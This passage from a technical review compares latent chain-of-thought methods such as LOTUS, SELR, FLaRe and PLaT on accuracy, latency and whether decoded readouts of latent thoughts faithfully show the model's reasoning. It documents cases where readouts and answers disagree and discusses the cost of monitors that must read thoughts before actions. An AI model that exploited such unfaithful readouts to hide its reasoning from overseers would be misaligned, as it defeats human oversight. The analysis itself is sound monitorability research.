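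One of these questions is about a bus driver who drives two hours a day, at 12 kilometers per hour on three days and 9 on the other two. The training solution adds up the hours first, while the alternative starts with the daily distances, 24 and 18 kilometers. In the readout, 24 was the most probable token at position 142, and 18 was the second most probable at position 116. A tool that removed the debris would remove both numbers, because the training solution has only five steps, which puts position 142 in a block with no target, and position 116 seems to be well past the end of the fifth equation.

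It is also unclear whether 24 and 18 are traces of an alternative solution, because they are products of numbers in the question. A better control would be products that no valid solution needs, such as 5 × 12 = 60. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compared Coconut and CODI with SIM-CoT and another strongly supervised method, and found that stronger supervision made the latent thoughts less able to represent alternatives.

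At run time, LOTUS loops over the latent positions and then writes the answer directly from the final vectors, without decoding any intermediate text. Projecting those vectors to words is useful for training and inspection, but a developer could skip it at run time without changing any answers. In CoLT, by contrast, the main model continues from the decoded text. LOTUS's readout and answer come from the same vectors but can disagree.

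In a problem about a download that fails partway and has to start again, the decoded text would have led a reader to predict the wrong output for both LOTUS and LOTUS-aux. The correct answer is 160 minutes. Two blocks of the LOTUS readout contained "140 + 20 = 120", but the model answered 180. With LOTUS-aux, the decoder's text ended in 140, but the model answered 120.

### SELR: one model that reasons and writes out its reasoning

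*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to reason in latent states and to decode them into text, without a separate decoder. In its design, SELR (Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning), the model feeds back hidden states as Coconut does and then answers. To read the latent thoughts, a developer gives them to the model in a new context, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain. An answer loss trains the model to reason and answer, and one of two decoding losses trains it to write out the reasoning.

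The full-chain loss asks for the whole written solution $C$ from all the latent thoughts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\log p\big(C \mid \text{instruction},\, z_1, \dots, z_n\big)$$

The single-step loss asks for one step $C_i$ from its own latent thought:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\frac{1}{|C_i|}\log p\big(C_i \mid \text{instruction},\, z_i\big)$$

The single-step loss requires exactly one latent thought per written step. Each use of the loss trains on one randomly chosen step. The best-performing version favors later steps, making each step twice as likely to be chosen as the one before it. For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues start with the single-step loss, then switch to the full-chain loss with the number of latent thoughts fixed at six.

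Neither formula includes the question, so the model can't solve the problem again while decoding. It has to take the numbers in the text from the latent thoughts or calculate them from what those thoughts contain.

The latent thoughts could store only the facts of the question, and the model could do the arithmetic while writing the explanation. Zhao and colleagues give an example consistent with this. A problem asks how long a ship's return trip takes if it sails out from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded text was 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 / 6 = 5, which is correct, but the model had answered 2. It may have worked out the 5 only when asked to explain its answer.

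On GSM8K, SELR reached 42.5% with a 1B Llama model, compared with 30.8% for Coconut in the same study. Coconut with SIM-CoT scored about the same as SELR, but explicit chain of thought scored 64.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the reasoning, because the explicit model fell to 10.3% when they stopped its reasoning after six tokens. That model had never learned to reason in six tokens, so the test is weak evidence for their explanation.

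The decoding losses improve accuracy somewhat, and the gain depends on how they are used. In a one-stage version of the training, removing the full-chain loss lowered the GSM8K score from 35.0% to 34.0%. In the two-stage version, removing the single-step loss from the first stage lowered the score from 42.5% to 38.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also applied SELR to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text. The training data divide each solution into a summary of the question, a caption for the image and the reasoning, so the model learns three latent thoughts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was as follows:

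| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% |
| Trained to write out the reasoning | 61.3% |
| Heima, an earlier design with separate decoders | 60.9% |
| SELR with the answer loss only | 61.5% |
| SELR with the full-chain loss | 63.7% |
| SELR with the single-step loss | 63.5% |

Adding the decoding loss turned a small drop in performance into a small gain. Written reasoning is a weak baseline here, because training on it made the model worse. SELR also scored lower than the original model on MMVet, which includes long free-form answers.

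The decoded text is fluent but not very accurate. GPT-4o compared it with the written solutions on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means related but with notable discrepancies. With the single-step loss, summaries scored up to 4.3, captions 3.3 and reasoning 3.4. Heima scored 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2, even though it used three decoders, each more than twice the size of SELR's model. The decoded captions and reasoning are therefore likely to contain a fair number of wrong details.

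The conference page for *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* says the explanations show "how the model actually reached its conclusion". The paper more cautiously uses "self-explainable" to mean that the model can decode its latent thoughts into text, with no guarantee that the text is the true reasoning.

### Choosing how to tie latent thoughts to text

LOTUS and LOTUS-aux give the cleanest comparison of an output head with a separate decoder, because the rest of the architecture is the same. They were almost equally accurate at 3B (70.0% and 69.9%), but the decoder version did worse at 1B (55.4% against 57.3%) and much worse on GPT-2 (35.5% against 44.1%). The decoder was also a full-size copy of the model, which adds to the compute needed for training, but Fan and colleagues found smaller decoders unstable.

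The output head has another advantage for a reviewer. It applies a single matrix to each vector, so it can't do a multi-step calculation that the model didn't do, whereas a decoder can. If SIM-CoT's decoder gets 0.3 and 120 from a latent thought, for example, it may be able to multiply them itself to get 36. But the decoder's text is easier to read and can express a whole step from one vector.

An output head needs more than one vector per step. LOTUS dropped to 49.7% with only one. A decoder can work with one, but Chen and colleagues still gained about four points by using two. LOTUS can use one position per token because it processes the positions in parallel. Coconut's loop would need a separate pass for each position, so it would be no faster than writing the steps. LOTUS also has to fix the number of blocks in advance. Six blocks cover 99% of the training problems, and the model writes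 any remaining steps as text. A solution of several thousand tokens would need several thousand latent positions.

All three designs need written solutions to train on, and most of these losses need the solutions divided into steps. GSM8K-Aug is easy to divide because each equation is a step. When Zhao and colleagues also trained the vision-language model on less structured solutions, SELR averaged 59.8% on the same six benchmarks, above a model trained to write those solutions (48.4%) but below the original model (62.9%). A developer could generate solutions with a model that reasons in text, but the latent thoughts would then learn to imitate that model's steps.

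Training for readability also makes a good readout weaker evidence of how the model reasons. CODI's latent thoughts weren't trained to display intermediate results, so when those results show up, the model probably computed them to use in solving the problem. In LOTUS, they may be there partly because the step loss trains the model to produce them. Without that loss, the 3B model still solved 63.3% of problems while the output head found the correct token only 9.4% of the time, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on steps that people can read this way. SIM-CoT's step targets don't guarantee that the model uses its latent thoughts either. On a set of logic puzzles, Cui and colleagues found that CODI with SIM-CoT was about as accurate without latent thoughts.

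## Compressing whole chains of thought into codes a decoder can expand

SIM-CoT, LOTUS and SELR shape the latent thoughts while the model learns to reason with them. Another approach is to decide what the latent thoughts should look like before that training starts. An encoder first learns to compress written solutions into a short code, and a decoder learns to turn the code back into text. A language model then learns to produce the code from the question alone and to use it to answer. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer, but anyone who wants to see the reasoning can run the decoder on the code.

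In *Token Assorted*, Su and colleagues used such codes for the start of a solution. When the codes replaced the whole solution, the model lost most of the benefit of reasoning. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced whole solutions with one block of latent vectors for each sentence. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) built on this in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*. Their design, FLaRe (Flow-based Latent Reasoning), compresses the whole solution into a single code. They also tested most of their design choices separately, so FLaRe shows more clearly than other designs what makes a code usable.

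### How FLaRe turns a solution into a code

FLaRe's encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to pass data through a narrow bottleneck. Suppose each of Lucy's orange trees bears 4 oranges, she sells them for $2 each, and she wants to earn $80. In symbols, the solution is 4 × 2 = 8, 80 / 8 = 10. The encoder, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, reads this solution $r$ followed by eight slot tokens. At each slot it outputs the means and variances of 512 normal distributions, and the program draws the code $z$ at random from them. The code therefore consists of 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers. The decoder, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, sees only $z$ and has to write $r$. Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

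$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\log p_{\text{dec}}(r \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is small when the decoder reproduces the solution. The second pulls the encoder's distribution $q$ toward a standard normal, but only weakly because $\beta$ is 0.00001.

FLaRe's final version adds a third term, for writing the same solution in full sentences. For this task the decoder also reads the question, because the symbols leave out names, units and wording. A reviewer can get either equations or prose from the same thought. The equations are better evidence of what the thought contains, because their numbers must come from the code or the decoder's own arithmetic, while the prose can take numbers from the question.

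### How the model produces a code

A second model, also a 1-billion-parameter Llama, learns to produce codes by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into data in small steps. In training, the program takes the code $\bar{z}$ of a known solution (the encoder's means, rescaled) and mixes it with noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar{z}$$

The model sees the mixture, the value of $t$ and the question $q$, and predicts the direction from the noise to the code:

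$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \big\lVert v(z_t, t, q) - (\bar{z} - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

If one of the 4,096 numbers is −1 in the noise and 3 in the code, the right prediction for it is 4 at every $t$. To answer a new question, the program starts from pure noise and takes 20 steps, each adding one-twentieth of the model's current prediction. With perfect predictions, that number would go from −1 to −0.8 to −0.6 and so on until it reached 3. At each step, the program also runs the model without the question and amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which gives the question more influence. All eight slots change together, so the steps of the solution don't appear one by one.

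The finished code $\hat{z}$ is the latent thought. The same model then takes the question and $\hat{z}$ as input and writes the answer in ordinary tokens. Different noise can lead to a different thought, so FLaRe can generate several solutions to one question, whereas Coconut and CODI always produce the same thoughts for the same question.

Most of the training has to use mixtures that are nearly pure noise. In half of FLaRe's training mixtures, the code makes up less than about 12%. Sampling $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gave the worst results of the options Ouali and colleagues tried, because the model then mainly learned to remove noise from codes that had little left.

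### Two readings of the same thought

Ouali and colleagues score each thought in two ways. The direct reading, the only one users receive, is the answer the model writes from the question and the thought. For the decoded reading, the decoder writes out the equations from the thought, without the question, and a program takes the last number as the answer. On GSM8K, the finished model scores 59.1% on the direct reading and 62.6% on the decoded reading.

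Decoded accuracy measures whether the thought leads to a correct solution, and direct accuracy measures whether the model can use it. At first, the model learned to answer from exact codes, which it never gets at run time. Training it half the time on its own rough thoughts made it better at using them without improving the thoughts themselves. Direct accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.3%, while decoded accuracy stayed at about 57%.

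The decoded reading is also less sensitive to errors in the thought, because the decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly wrong thought into a well-formed solution. Like SIM-CoT's decoder, it may do some of the arithmetic itself.

The gap means that the readout and the model's answer sometimes disagree. A difference of 3.5 points on 1,319 problems implies that in at least 46 of them, the decoded solution ends in the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. The number of disagreements is probably higher, since the model's answer may be the only right one on other problems. A monitoring tool could compare the last number of the readout with the model's answer and flag every mismatch. A match would not prove that the answer depends on the decoded steps. Ouali and colleagues test that dependence separately by swapping thoughts between similar problems.

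### Why a more exact code can work worse

A builder might expect the best code to be the one from which the decoder can most reliably rebuild the solution. FLaRe's ablations contradict this. The reconstruction column gives the share of new solutions that the decoder reproduced exactly, and the other columns give accuracy on GSM8K, all in percent:

| Code | Reconstruction | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
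| 8 slots of 256 numbers | 93.7 | 42.7 | 48.1 |
| 8 slots of 512 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| 8 slots of 768 | 96.4 | 44.4 | 49.7 |
| 16 slots of 512 | 98.6 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| 32 slots of 512 | 99.4 | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Going from 8 to 32 slots improved reconstruction but nearly halved direct accuracy. Across 66 autoencoders with different sizes, training data and losses, the correlation between reconstruction and decoded accuracy was −0.12, close to zero. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model has to generate everything in the code from the question alone, so it must also get every extra detail right.

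The code also has to tolerate small errors, because a generated thought rarely matches any real code exactly. During the autoencoder's training, FLaRe replaces 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones, adds noise to half of the codes and randomly drops parts of them. These corruptions lowered reconstruction from 99.8% to 96.8% but raised direct accuracy from 43.8% to 47.1%. Without them, a slightly inaccurate thought could keep the right plan but decode to different numbers, which a reviewer could easily mistake for bad reasoning. But this tolerance also means that many slightly different thoughts decode to the same text, even though the model may answer differently from them.

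Encoding symbolic solutions worked much better than encoding prose. With eight slots, the autoencoder reproduced 98.5% of symbolic solutions exactly but only 43.8% of prose ones, and direct accuracy was 48.6% with symbols and 40.9% with prose. Training the decoder to write both forms from a symbolic code raised direct accuracy to 50.7%. This version's decoded accuracy is less clear because the paper reports 61.3% in one table and 56.9% in another for what seems to be the same autoencoder. The higher figure may come from the prose output, for which the decoder can read the question.

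A stronger decoder also improved accuracy. Direct accuracy was 37.2% with a frozen 1-billion-parameter decoder and 47.1% with the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter decoder. In SIM-CoT, however, decoders larger than the main model reduced accuracy. Ouali and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder lets the encoder leave out details the decoder can restore, which makes the code easier to generate. If so, a stronger decoder also makes the readout weaker evidence, because more of the text comes from the decoder.

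### Training FLaRe on its own thoughts

FLaRe's second training stage uses 100,000 new questions that have answers but no written solutions. For each question, the model produces eight thoughts, and the decoder writes each one out as a solution. The encoder then turns every distinct solution that ends in the right answer into a new target code for the flow loss. An answer loss also trains the model, with its gradient passing back through every step from the written answer to the fresh noise.

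| Version | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 55.3 | 61.3 |
| Full second stage | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| Without the new target codes | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Without checking final answers | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Without the answer loss | 55.1 | 60.7 |

The answer loss accounts for the whole gain in direct accuracy. Training on the model's own verified solutions adds almost nothing to direct accuracy and one point to decoded accuracy, while training on unverified ones hurts. A solution counts as verified if its last number is right, so one with a wrong step can still pass the check and become a training target. This stage therefore does not ensure that the decoded steps are sound.

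### Codes from a fixed list

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Discrete Latent Reasoning, which uses a fixed list of 10,000 codes, whereas FLaRe's thoughts can be any point in a continuous space. The method first renders each written solution as an image, solely to compress the text. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents, turns the image into a few vectors, and each vector is replaced with the nearest code on the list. A decoder learns to rebuild the text from these codes, with much the same loss as in *Token Assorted*. When Qwen3-VL's image encoder was used instead, solutions took about 31 codes on average rather than 5, and accuracy was 3 points lower.

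The codes become new tokens in a language model's vocabulary, as in *Token Assorted*. On GSM8K, the model writes six or seven codes and then the answer, while a written solution takes about 120 tokens.

The last training stage is reinforcement learning, and part of the reward is meant to keep the codes meaningful. The decoder expands the codes into text, and a frozen language model has to answer the problem from the question and that text. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. This reward is a weak check on the text, however, because the frozen model also sees the question and may solve a grade-school problem without the text.

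The decoded text usually gets the arithmetic right but mixes up details. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 for each of 5 overtime hours. The decoder correctly wrote 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but it called her Ethan and mentioned "extra comic pays". In another, two people share 90 slices of pizza, and the decoded text ended with 45 people at the party instead of 45 slices each. Chang and colleagues consider such swaps inconsequential, which is reasonable for arithmetic, but a reviewer checking which of two companies owes the other money needs the right names.

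In a more troubling example with larger numbers, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The problem is to find how many years it takes to start earning money. The model correctly answered 1, but the decoder wrote that the lemons earn 90 × $1.50 = $135 and then multiplied this by 12. These steps don't support the answer. The decoder may have misreported a correct calculation, or the model may have guessed that a tree with two million lemons pays for itself within a year. The model answered all six published examples correctly, and Chang and colleagues don't report how often the decoded steps are right.

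### What discrete codes gain and lose for a reader

A list of code numbers is a short, exact record of what the model fed back to itself. The same code always stands for the same vector, so a developer can collect all the problems in which code 4,217 occurs and look for what they have in common. The developer can also replace one code with another and run the model again. FLaRe's thoughts are harder to study this way because they almost never repeat exactly. Discrete codes also prevent the model from passing information through tiny differences between vectors that the decoder would ignore. Later positions can still attend to the hidden states computed at earlier codes, but the same is true of written text.

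The main loss is capacity, as in *Token Assorted*. With 10,000 codes to choose from, the six or seven codes for a GSM8K problem can hold about 26 digits. Names and units also take up this space, and the decoder can't get them from the question. This probably explains why Eliza became Ethan. In the lemon problem, just multiplying the lemons by their price would take 17 digits. The limit may also partly explain why a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 19.3% of GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers, compared with 52.3% when it wrote out its reasoning.

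A longer list of codes doesn't solve this. Accuracy rose when Chang and colleagues went from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, but leveled off or fell slightly between 10,000 and 40,000. Quadrupling the list adds only two bits per code. Letting the decoder read the question would fix most of the names, but readers could no longer tell which parts of the text came from the codes. Using more codes per solution would add capacity but reduce speed.

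### Guiding latent thoughts with images of text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuLaR*, also render written solutions as images but keep the latent thoughts continuous. They split a solution into sentences, and a frozen image encoder turns the picture of sentence $k$ into a single vector, which a small trainable network converts into a target $\hat{z}_k$. The language model predicts means $\mu_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma_k$ for its next latent thought, and a loss pulls them toward a normal distribution around the target:

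$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k - \hat{z}_k \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \sigma_k \rVert^2 - \sum_i \log \sigma_{k,i}$$

A second loss trains the output head to predict a randomly chosen token of the sentence from the latent thought. With only a loss on the answer, the model averaged 12.8% accuracy on four arithmetic datasets. Adding token prediction raised the average to only 13.1%, while adding the image targets instead raised it to 41.9%, and adding both raised it to 45.6%. Replacing the images with averaged token embeddings as targets gave 42.3%.

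ReGuLaR has no decoder that writes out its latent thoughts as text, although their targets come from images of readable text. At run time, the output head produces one token per latent thought, which the program uses to detect the end of the reasoning. The word loss treats all tokens of a sentence alike, so even a perfect latent thought would give a reader an unordered list of words. Reading the reasoning would require training a separate decoder.

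### Separating planning from writing

In PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts), the decoder writes all the text, including the answer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning and the answer into segments of up to eight tokens. A planner produces one latent vector per segment, using the question and the earlier vectors. The decoder turns each vector into text without seeing the question or the earlier segments, and the planner never receives that text. The planner and decoder train together on a decoder loss like SIM-CoT's, applied to these segments. Generation stops when the decoder finishes an answer, so the number of vectors can vary.

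PLaT therefore has no gap between a direct and a decoded reading. But unlike CoLT, it doesn't use the text of earlier steps to produce later steps or the answer.

The decoder can also turn one vector into several different texts. The planner always gives the same vectors for a question, so any variety comes from sampling in the decoder. Ten samples from the same vector gave 4.6 different segments on average, of which 4.3 were compatible with the reference solution. A single sample therefore shows only one of several possible meanings of the vector. Neighboring segments may also not fit together, since one could continue a different solution from the one before it. Giving the decoder the earlier vectors raised single-attempt accuracy only from 36.2% to 38.5%, but neither of the two published variants that give the decoder more context lets it see the text it has already written.

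This variety is useful when a system can check many candidate answers. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT found a correct answer for 80.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI and 93.2% for explicit chain of thought. The paper's ethics statement says the usefulness of the decoded text for auditing "remains unverified".

### How accurate the designs are

All four designs have results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, in percent, with the figures that each paper lists for explicit chain of thought and for CODI:

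| Design | Accuracy | Explicit chain of thought | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 59.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | 43.4 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| PLaT | 36.2 | 50.0 | 54.6 |
| ReGuLaR | 34.9 | not listed | 13.3 |

*ReGuLaR* and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* both claim to improve on earlier latent reasoning methods, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. Both papers list CODI at 13.3%, while CODI's own paper reports 55.6%, and Ouali and colleagues got the same result from the released model. Both designs score well below 55.6%.

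FLaRe's lead over CODI also needs qualifying because FLaRe had more training data. A larger language model wrote 216,000 additional solutions for it, and the second stage added the 100,000 new questions. In an ablation without the additional solutions, the first stage reached a direct accuracy of 51.9%, below CODI. The comparison with LaDiR is fairer because Ouali and colleagues trained their own version of it on the same solutions. That version reached 40.6%, against 55.3% for FLaRe's first stage. Kang and colleagues reported better results for the original LaDiR, which beat explicit chain of thought on average across seven mathematics benchmarks, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model and different training data.

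The accuracy gap with written reasoning is larger on harder problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, Discrete Latent Reasoning solved 54.0% of MATH-500 using about 30 codes per problem, compared with 69.4% for written solutions of about 311 tokens. A 1-billion-parameter PLaT model solved 2.5% on a single attempt, compared with 16.2% for written reasoning. Ouali and colleagues tested FLaRe only on arithmetic word problems. They also used a language model to convert competition-style solutions into symbols, but adding these to the training data lowered direct accuracy on GSM8K from 51.9% to 46.3%.

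## Measuring how much time and compute the designs save

On GSM8K, Discrete Latent Reasoning replaces about 120 written tokens with six or seven codes, a roughly 18-fold reduction. The overall speedup is smaller because reading the question and writing the answer take as long as before. In other designs, a latent thought takes several runs of the model, or each run covers many positions at once. The size of a saving therefore depends on whether one counts tokens, model runs, compute or time.

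### Tokens, passes, arithmetic and time

The easiest thing to count is how many tokens or latent thoughts the model produces. The number of sequential passes is a better guide to how long a user waits. The amount of arithmetic depends on how many positions the model processes in all those passes together. For a model with $N$ parameters, and leaving attention aside,

$$\text{operations} \approx 2N \times \text{passes} \times \text{positions per pass}$$

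because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per position.

The table applies this to GSM8K problems with solutions written as equations. It includes PCCoT (Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought), which trains with a CODI-style distillation loss but updates 24 latent thoughts together over three rounds instead of producing them one at a time. Ouali and colleagues measured the 24 passes for explicit reasoning with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

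| Design | Passes while reasoning | Positions per pass | Positions processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| CODI | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| PCCoT | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| FLaRe, two denoising steps | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| LOTUS | 6 | 150 | 900 |

FLaRe needs two passes per denoising step because it runs the model both with and without the question.

LOTUS needs a quarter as many passes as explicit reasoning but almost 40 times as much arithmetic. It is still faster when a GPU handles one question at a time, because most of the time in each pass then goes to fetching the model's weights from memory, and the GPU can apply those weights to 150 positions almost as quickly as to one. When Fan and colleagues widened the latent block from 6 to 300 positions at run time, the thinking phase lengthened only from 111 to 141 milliseconds.

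LOTUS might be no faster on a busy server, or even slower, because the server processes tokens from many users in each pass and so has much less spare capacity for arithmetic. The latency tests of LOTUS and FLaRe were both run on one question at a time, so they don't cover this case.

### From faster thinking to faster answers

If thinking takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole response becomes faster by a factor of

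$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a response takes 1,000 milliseconds, of which thinking takes 800. If thinking becomes 2.5 times faster, it takes 320 milliseconds. The other 200 don't change, so the total is 520 milliseconds, and the response is about 1.9 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the response would be only five times faster.

Fan and colleagues timed each phase for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, a data-center GPU. The times are averages per GSM8K question, in milliseconds:

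| Phase | Explicit chain of thought | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 15.9 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.7 |
| Thinking | 338.8 | 88.2 | 162.7 | 133.0 |
| Writing the answer | 29.5 | 30.4 | 59.2 | 31.5 |
| Total | 384.2 | 135.1 | 251.4 | 181.2 |

LOTUS makes thinking 2.5 times faster and the whole response 2.1 times faster. CODI is even faster, but at this size it was about nine points less accurate than LOTUS.

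SIM-CoT can probably run faster than its column shows. Fan and colleagues ran it with extra adapter matrices, which slowed every phase. A developer could merge such matrices into the model's weights before deployment, and SIM-CoT should then take about as long as CODI.

### How the baseline changes the result

When solutions were written in full sentences, explicit reasoning took 963.6 milliseconds of thinking time and LOTUS took 140.8, which Fan and colleagues report as a 6.9-fold speedup. If reading the question and writing the answer take about as long as they do when solutions are written as equations, the whole response is roughly 5.3 times faster.

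LOTUS's speedup was larger for prose than for equations because the written chain was longer, while LOTUS's thinking time barely changed. But a builder could shorten that chain without latent reasoning. The explicit model that writes equations finishes its reasoning 2.8 times faster than the one that writes prose, is more accurate (71.5% against 68.4%), and produces steps people can read. A fair test of a latent design should compare it with the shortest written reasoning that keeps its accuracy.

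Zhao and colleagues report an 8.7-fold speedup for SELR that depends even more on the baseline. They timed three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write out its reasoning | 56.4% | 253.9 | 7.05 |
| Original model | 62.4% | 93.8 | 1.64 |
| SELR | 65.1% | 7.5 | 0.81 |

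The 8.7 figure compares SELR with the fine-tuned version, which is slower and less accurate than the original model. SELR is twice as fast as the original model and more accurate, but this speedup is much smaller than the twelvefold drop in tokens, presumably because processing the image and question takes about the same time in both cases. The token counts also leave out the decoded explanation, so they apply only when SELR's latent reasoning isn't decoded into text.

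The length of a written GSM8K solution varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues say their explicit 1B model writes over 150 tokens per question, while the one Ouali and colleagues timed writes about 28. Both models were trained on GSM8K-Aug, and both papers describe its steps as equations, so it isn't clear why the first model writes so much more. Six latent thoughts replace about 25 times as many tokens for the first model and fewer than five times as many for the second.

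### Speed at a given accuracy

Ouali and colleagues compared several designs on the same GPU, an RTX 3090, with 1B Llama models trained on GSM8K-Aug. They took the median time over 100 questions, again run one at a time. The last two columns are relative to explicit chain of thought.

| Method | Accuracy | Milliseconds | Speed | Share of explicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.3% | 40 | 6.7× | 51% |
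| Explicit chain of thought | 59.3% | 267 | 1.0× | 100% |
| Coconut | 36.0% | 104 | 2.6× | 61% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 136 | 2.0× | 94% |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 69 | 3.9× | 91% |
| FLaRe, two steps | 57.4% | 68 | 3.9× | 97% |
| FLaRe, twenty steps | 59.1% | 461 | 0.6× | 100% |

Speed is hard to judge without accuracy, because a model that doesn't reason at all is the fastest. Coconut takes more than twice as long as that model and gains less than six points of accuracy.

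FLaRe with two steps has the best combination of speed and accuracy in this table, though it also had more training data than CODI. With twenty steps, it is slower than writing the solution out. One denoising step takes 22 milliseconds and writing one token takes 9.7 milliseconds, so twenty steps take as long as writing about 45 tokens, and most GSM8K-Aug solutions are shorter than that.

LaDiR is even slower because it denoises a separate block for each reasoning step. Ouali and colleagues estimate that, with twenty denoising steps per block, their version would need about 130 passes and 1.5 seconds for an average question, more than five times as long as explicit reasoning.

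When responses are this short, a few extra tokens can noticeably change the total time. CODI and Coconut both use six latent thoughts, but CODI takes 32 milliseconds longer, nearly all of it because CODI writes three more tokens on average after it finishes reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' test, CODI and explicit reasoning spent about the same time on the answer phase, and CODI's total speedup was 2.8.

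### What it costs to read the thoughts

The times given so far don't include producing text for a reviewer. Some designs need almost no extra work to do this. Soft Thinking already computes the token probabilities, so a program only has to save them. Reading LOTUS through its output head takes less work than one more round of reasoning.

A separate decoder writes one token after another, which is the slow process latent reasoning was supposed to avoid. Decoding the thought after twenty steps raises FLaRe's total time from 461 to 959 milliseconds. The decoding alone takes almost twice as long as an entire response with explicit reasoning, partly because FLaRe's decoder has 3 billion parameters and the explicit model has only 1 billion. If a reviewer needs the text of every thought, explicit reasoning is therefore 3.6 times as fast here.

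A design with one latent thought per step, such as SIM-CoT, could shorten the wait for decoded text by decoding all the steps in parallel. The number of sequential passes would then depend on the length of the longest step instead of the whole solution. FLaRe can't do this because it uses a single code instead of one per step.

The decoder can also run after the user has the answer, which removes the user's wait but not the compute. This works for audits and incident investigations, but a monitor that has to approve an action before the model takes it would still have to wait for the text.

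Another way to save compute is to decode only a sample. If a system decodes a share $\rho$ of its thoughts, the average GPU time per question is

$$T_{\text{answer}} + \rho\, T_{\text{decode}}$$

With five denoising steps, FLaRe answers in 133 milliseconds, and decoding its latent reasoning takes about 500 more. If it decodes the reasoning for a fraction $\rho$ of questions, its average time per question reaches explicit reasoning's 267 milliseconds when $\rho$ is about 0.27. Above that, it uses more GPU time than a system that writes out its reasoning for every question.

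A developer could store every FLaRe thought and decode the relevant ones when a user complains or another monitor raises an alarm, instead of decoding a random sample. Each thought takes up only about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

### FLaRe's fast and readable settings

FLaRe's best speed and its best readout come from different settings. Ouali and colleagues' summary table gives its speed with two denoising steps, but they tested how readable the thoughts are with twenty. The number of steps affects the two readings of a thought very differently:

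| Denoising steps | Accuracy of the model's answer | Accuracy of the decoded solution | Milliseconds to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 36.6% | 47 |
| 5 | 58.5% | 60.8% | 133 |
| 20 | 59.1% | 62.6% | 461 |

Going from one step to five raises decoded accuracy by 24.2 points but raises the accuracy of the model's own answers by only 1.8 points. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model can answer from rough thoughts because it trained on them. It also receives the question as input, which the decoder doesn't.

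With one step, the decoded solution is often misleading. On at least 20% of the problems, it ends in a wrong answer even though the model answers correctly.

Two steps may be much better than one. Before its second training stage, FLaRe's decoded accuracy rose from 40.6% with one step to 58.2% with two, but only to 61.3% with twenty. If the finished model behaves similarly, its fast setting is fairly readable, but a builder would need to measure this directly rather than rely on readability scores from twenty steps.

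It also wouldn't help to answer after two steps and then run twenty to give the reviewer a clearer thought. A two-step run goes from noise to a finished code, so the twenty-step run has to start again and ends at a different vector. The text would describe a thought that the model didn't use for its answer. Five steps look like a good compromise. The model answers in half the time of explicit reasoning with 99% of its accuracy, and the decoded solutions are less than two points below their twenty-step accuracy.

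Most other designs have no such setting to adjust after training. PCCoT fell from 54.1% with its usual three rounds to 42.8% with twelve. LOTUS fell from 70.0% with six rounds to 63.5% with four, and a seventh round didn't help.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The latency results above come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly from short arithmetic problems. Half of the equation-style solutions in GSM8K-Aug have 21 tokens or fewer, and 90% have fewer than 35. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

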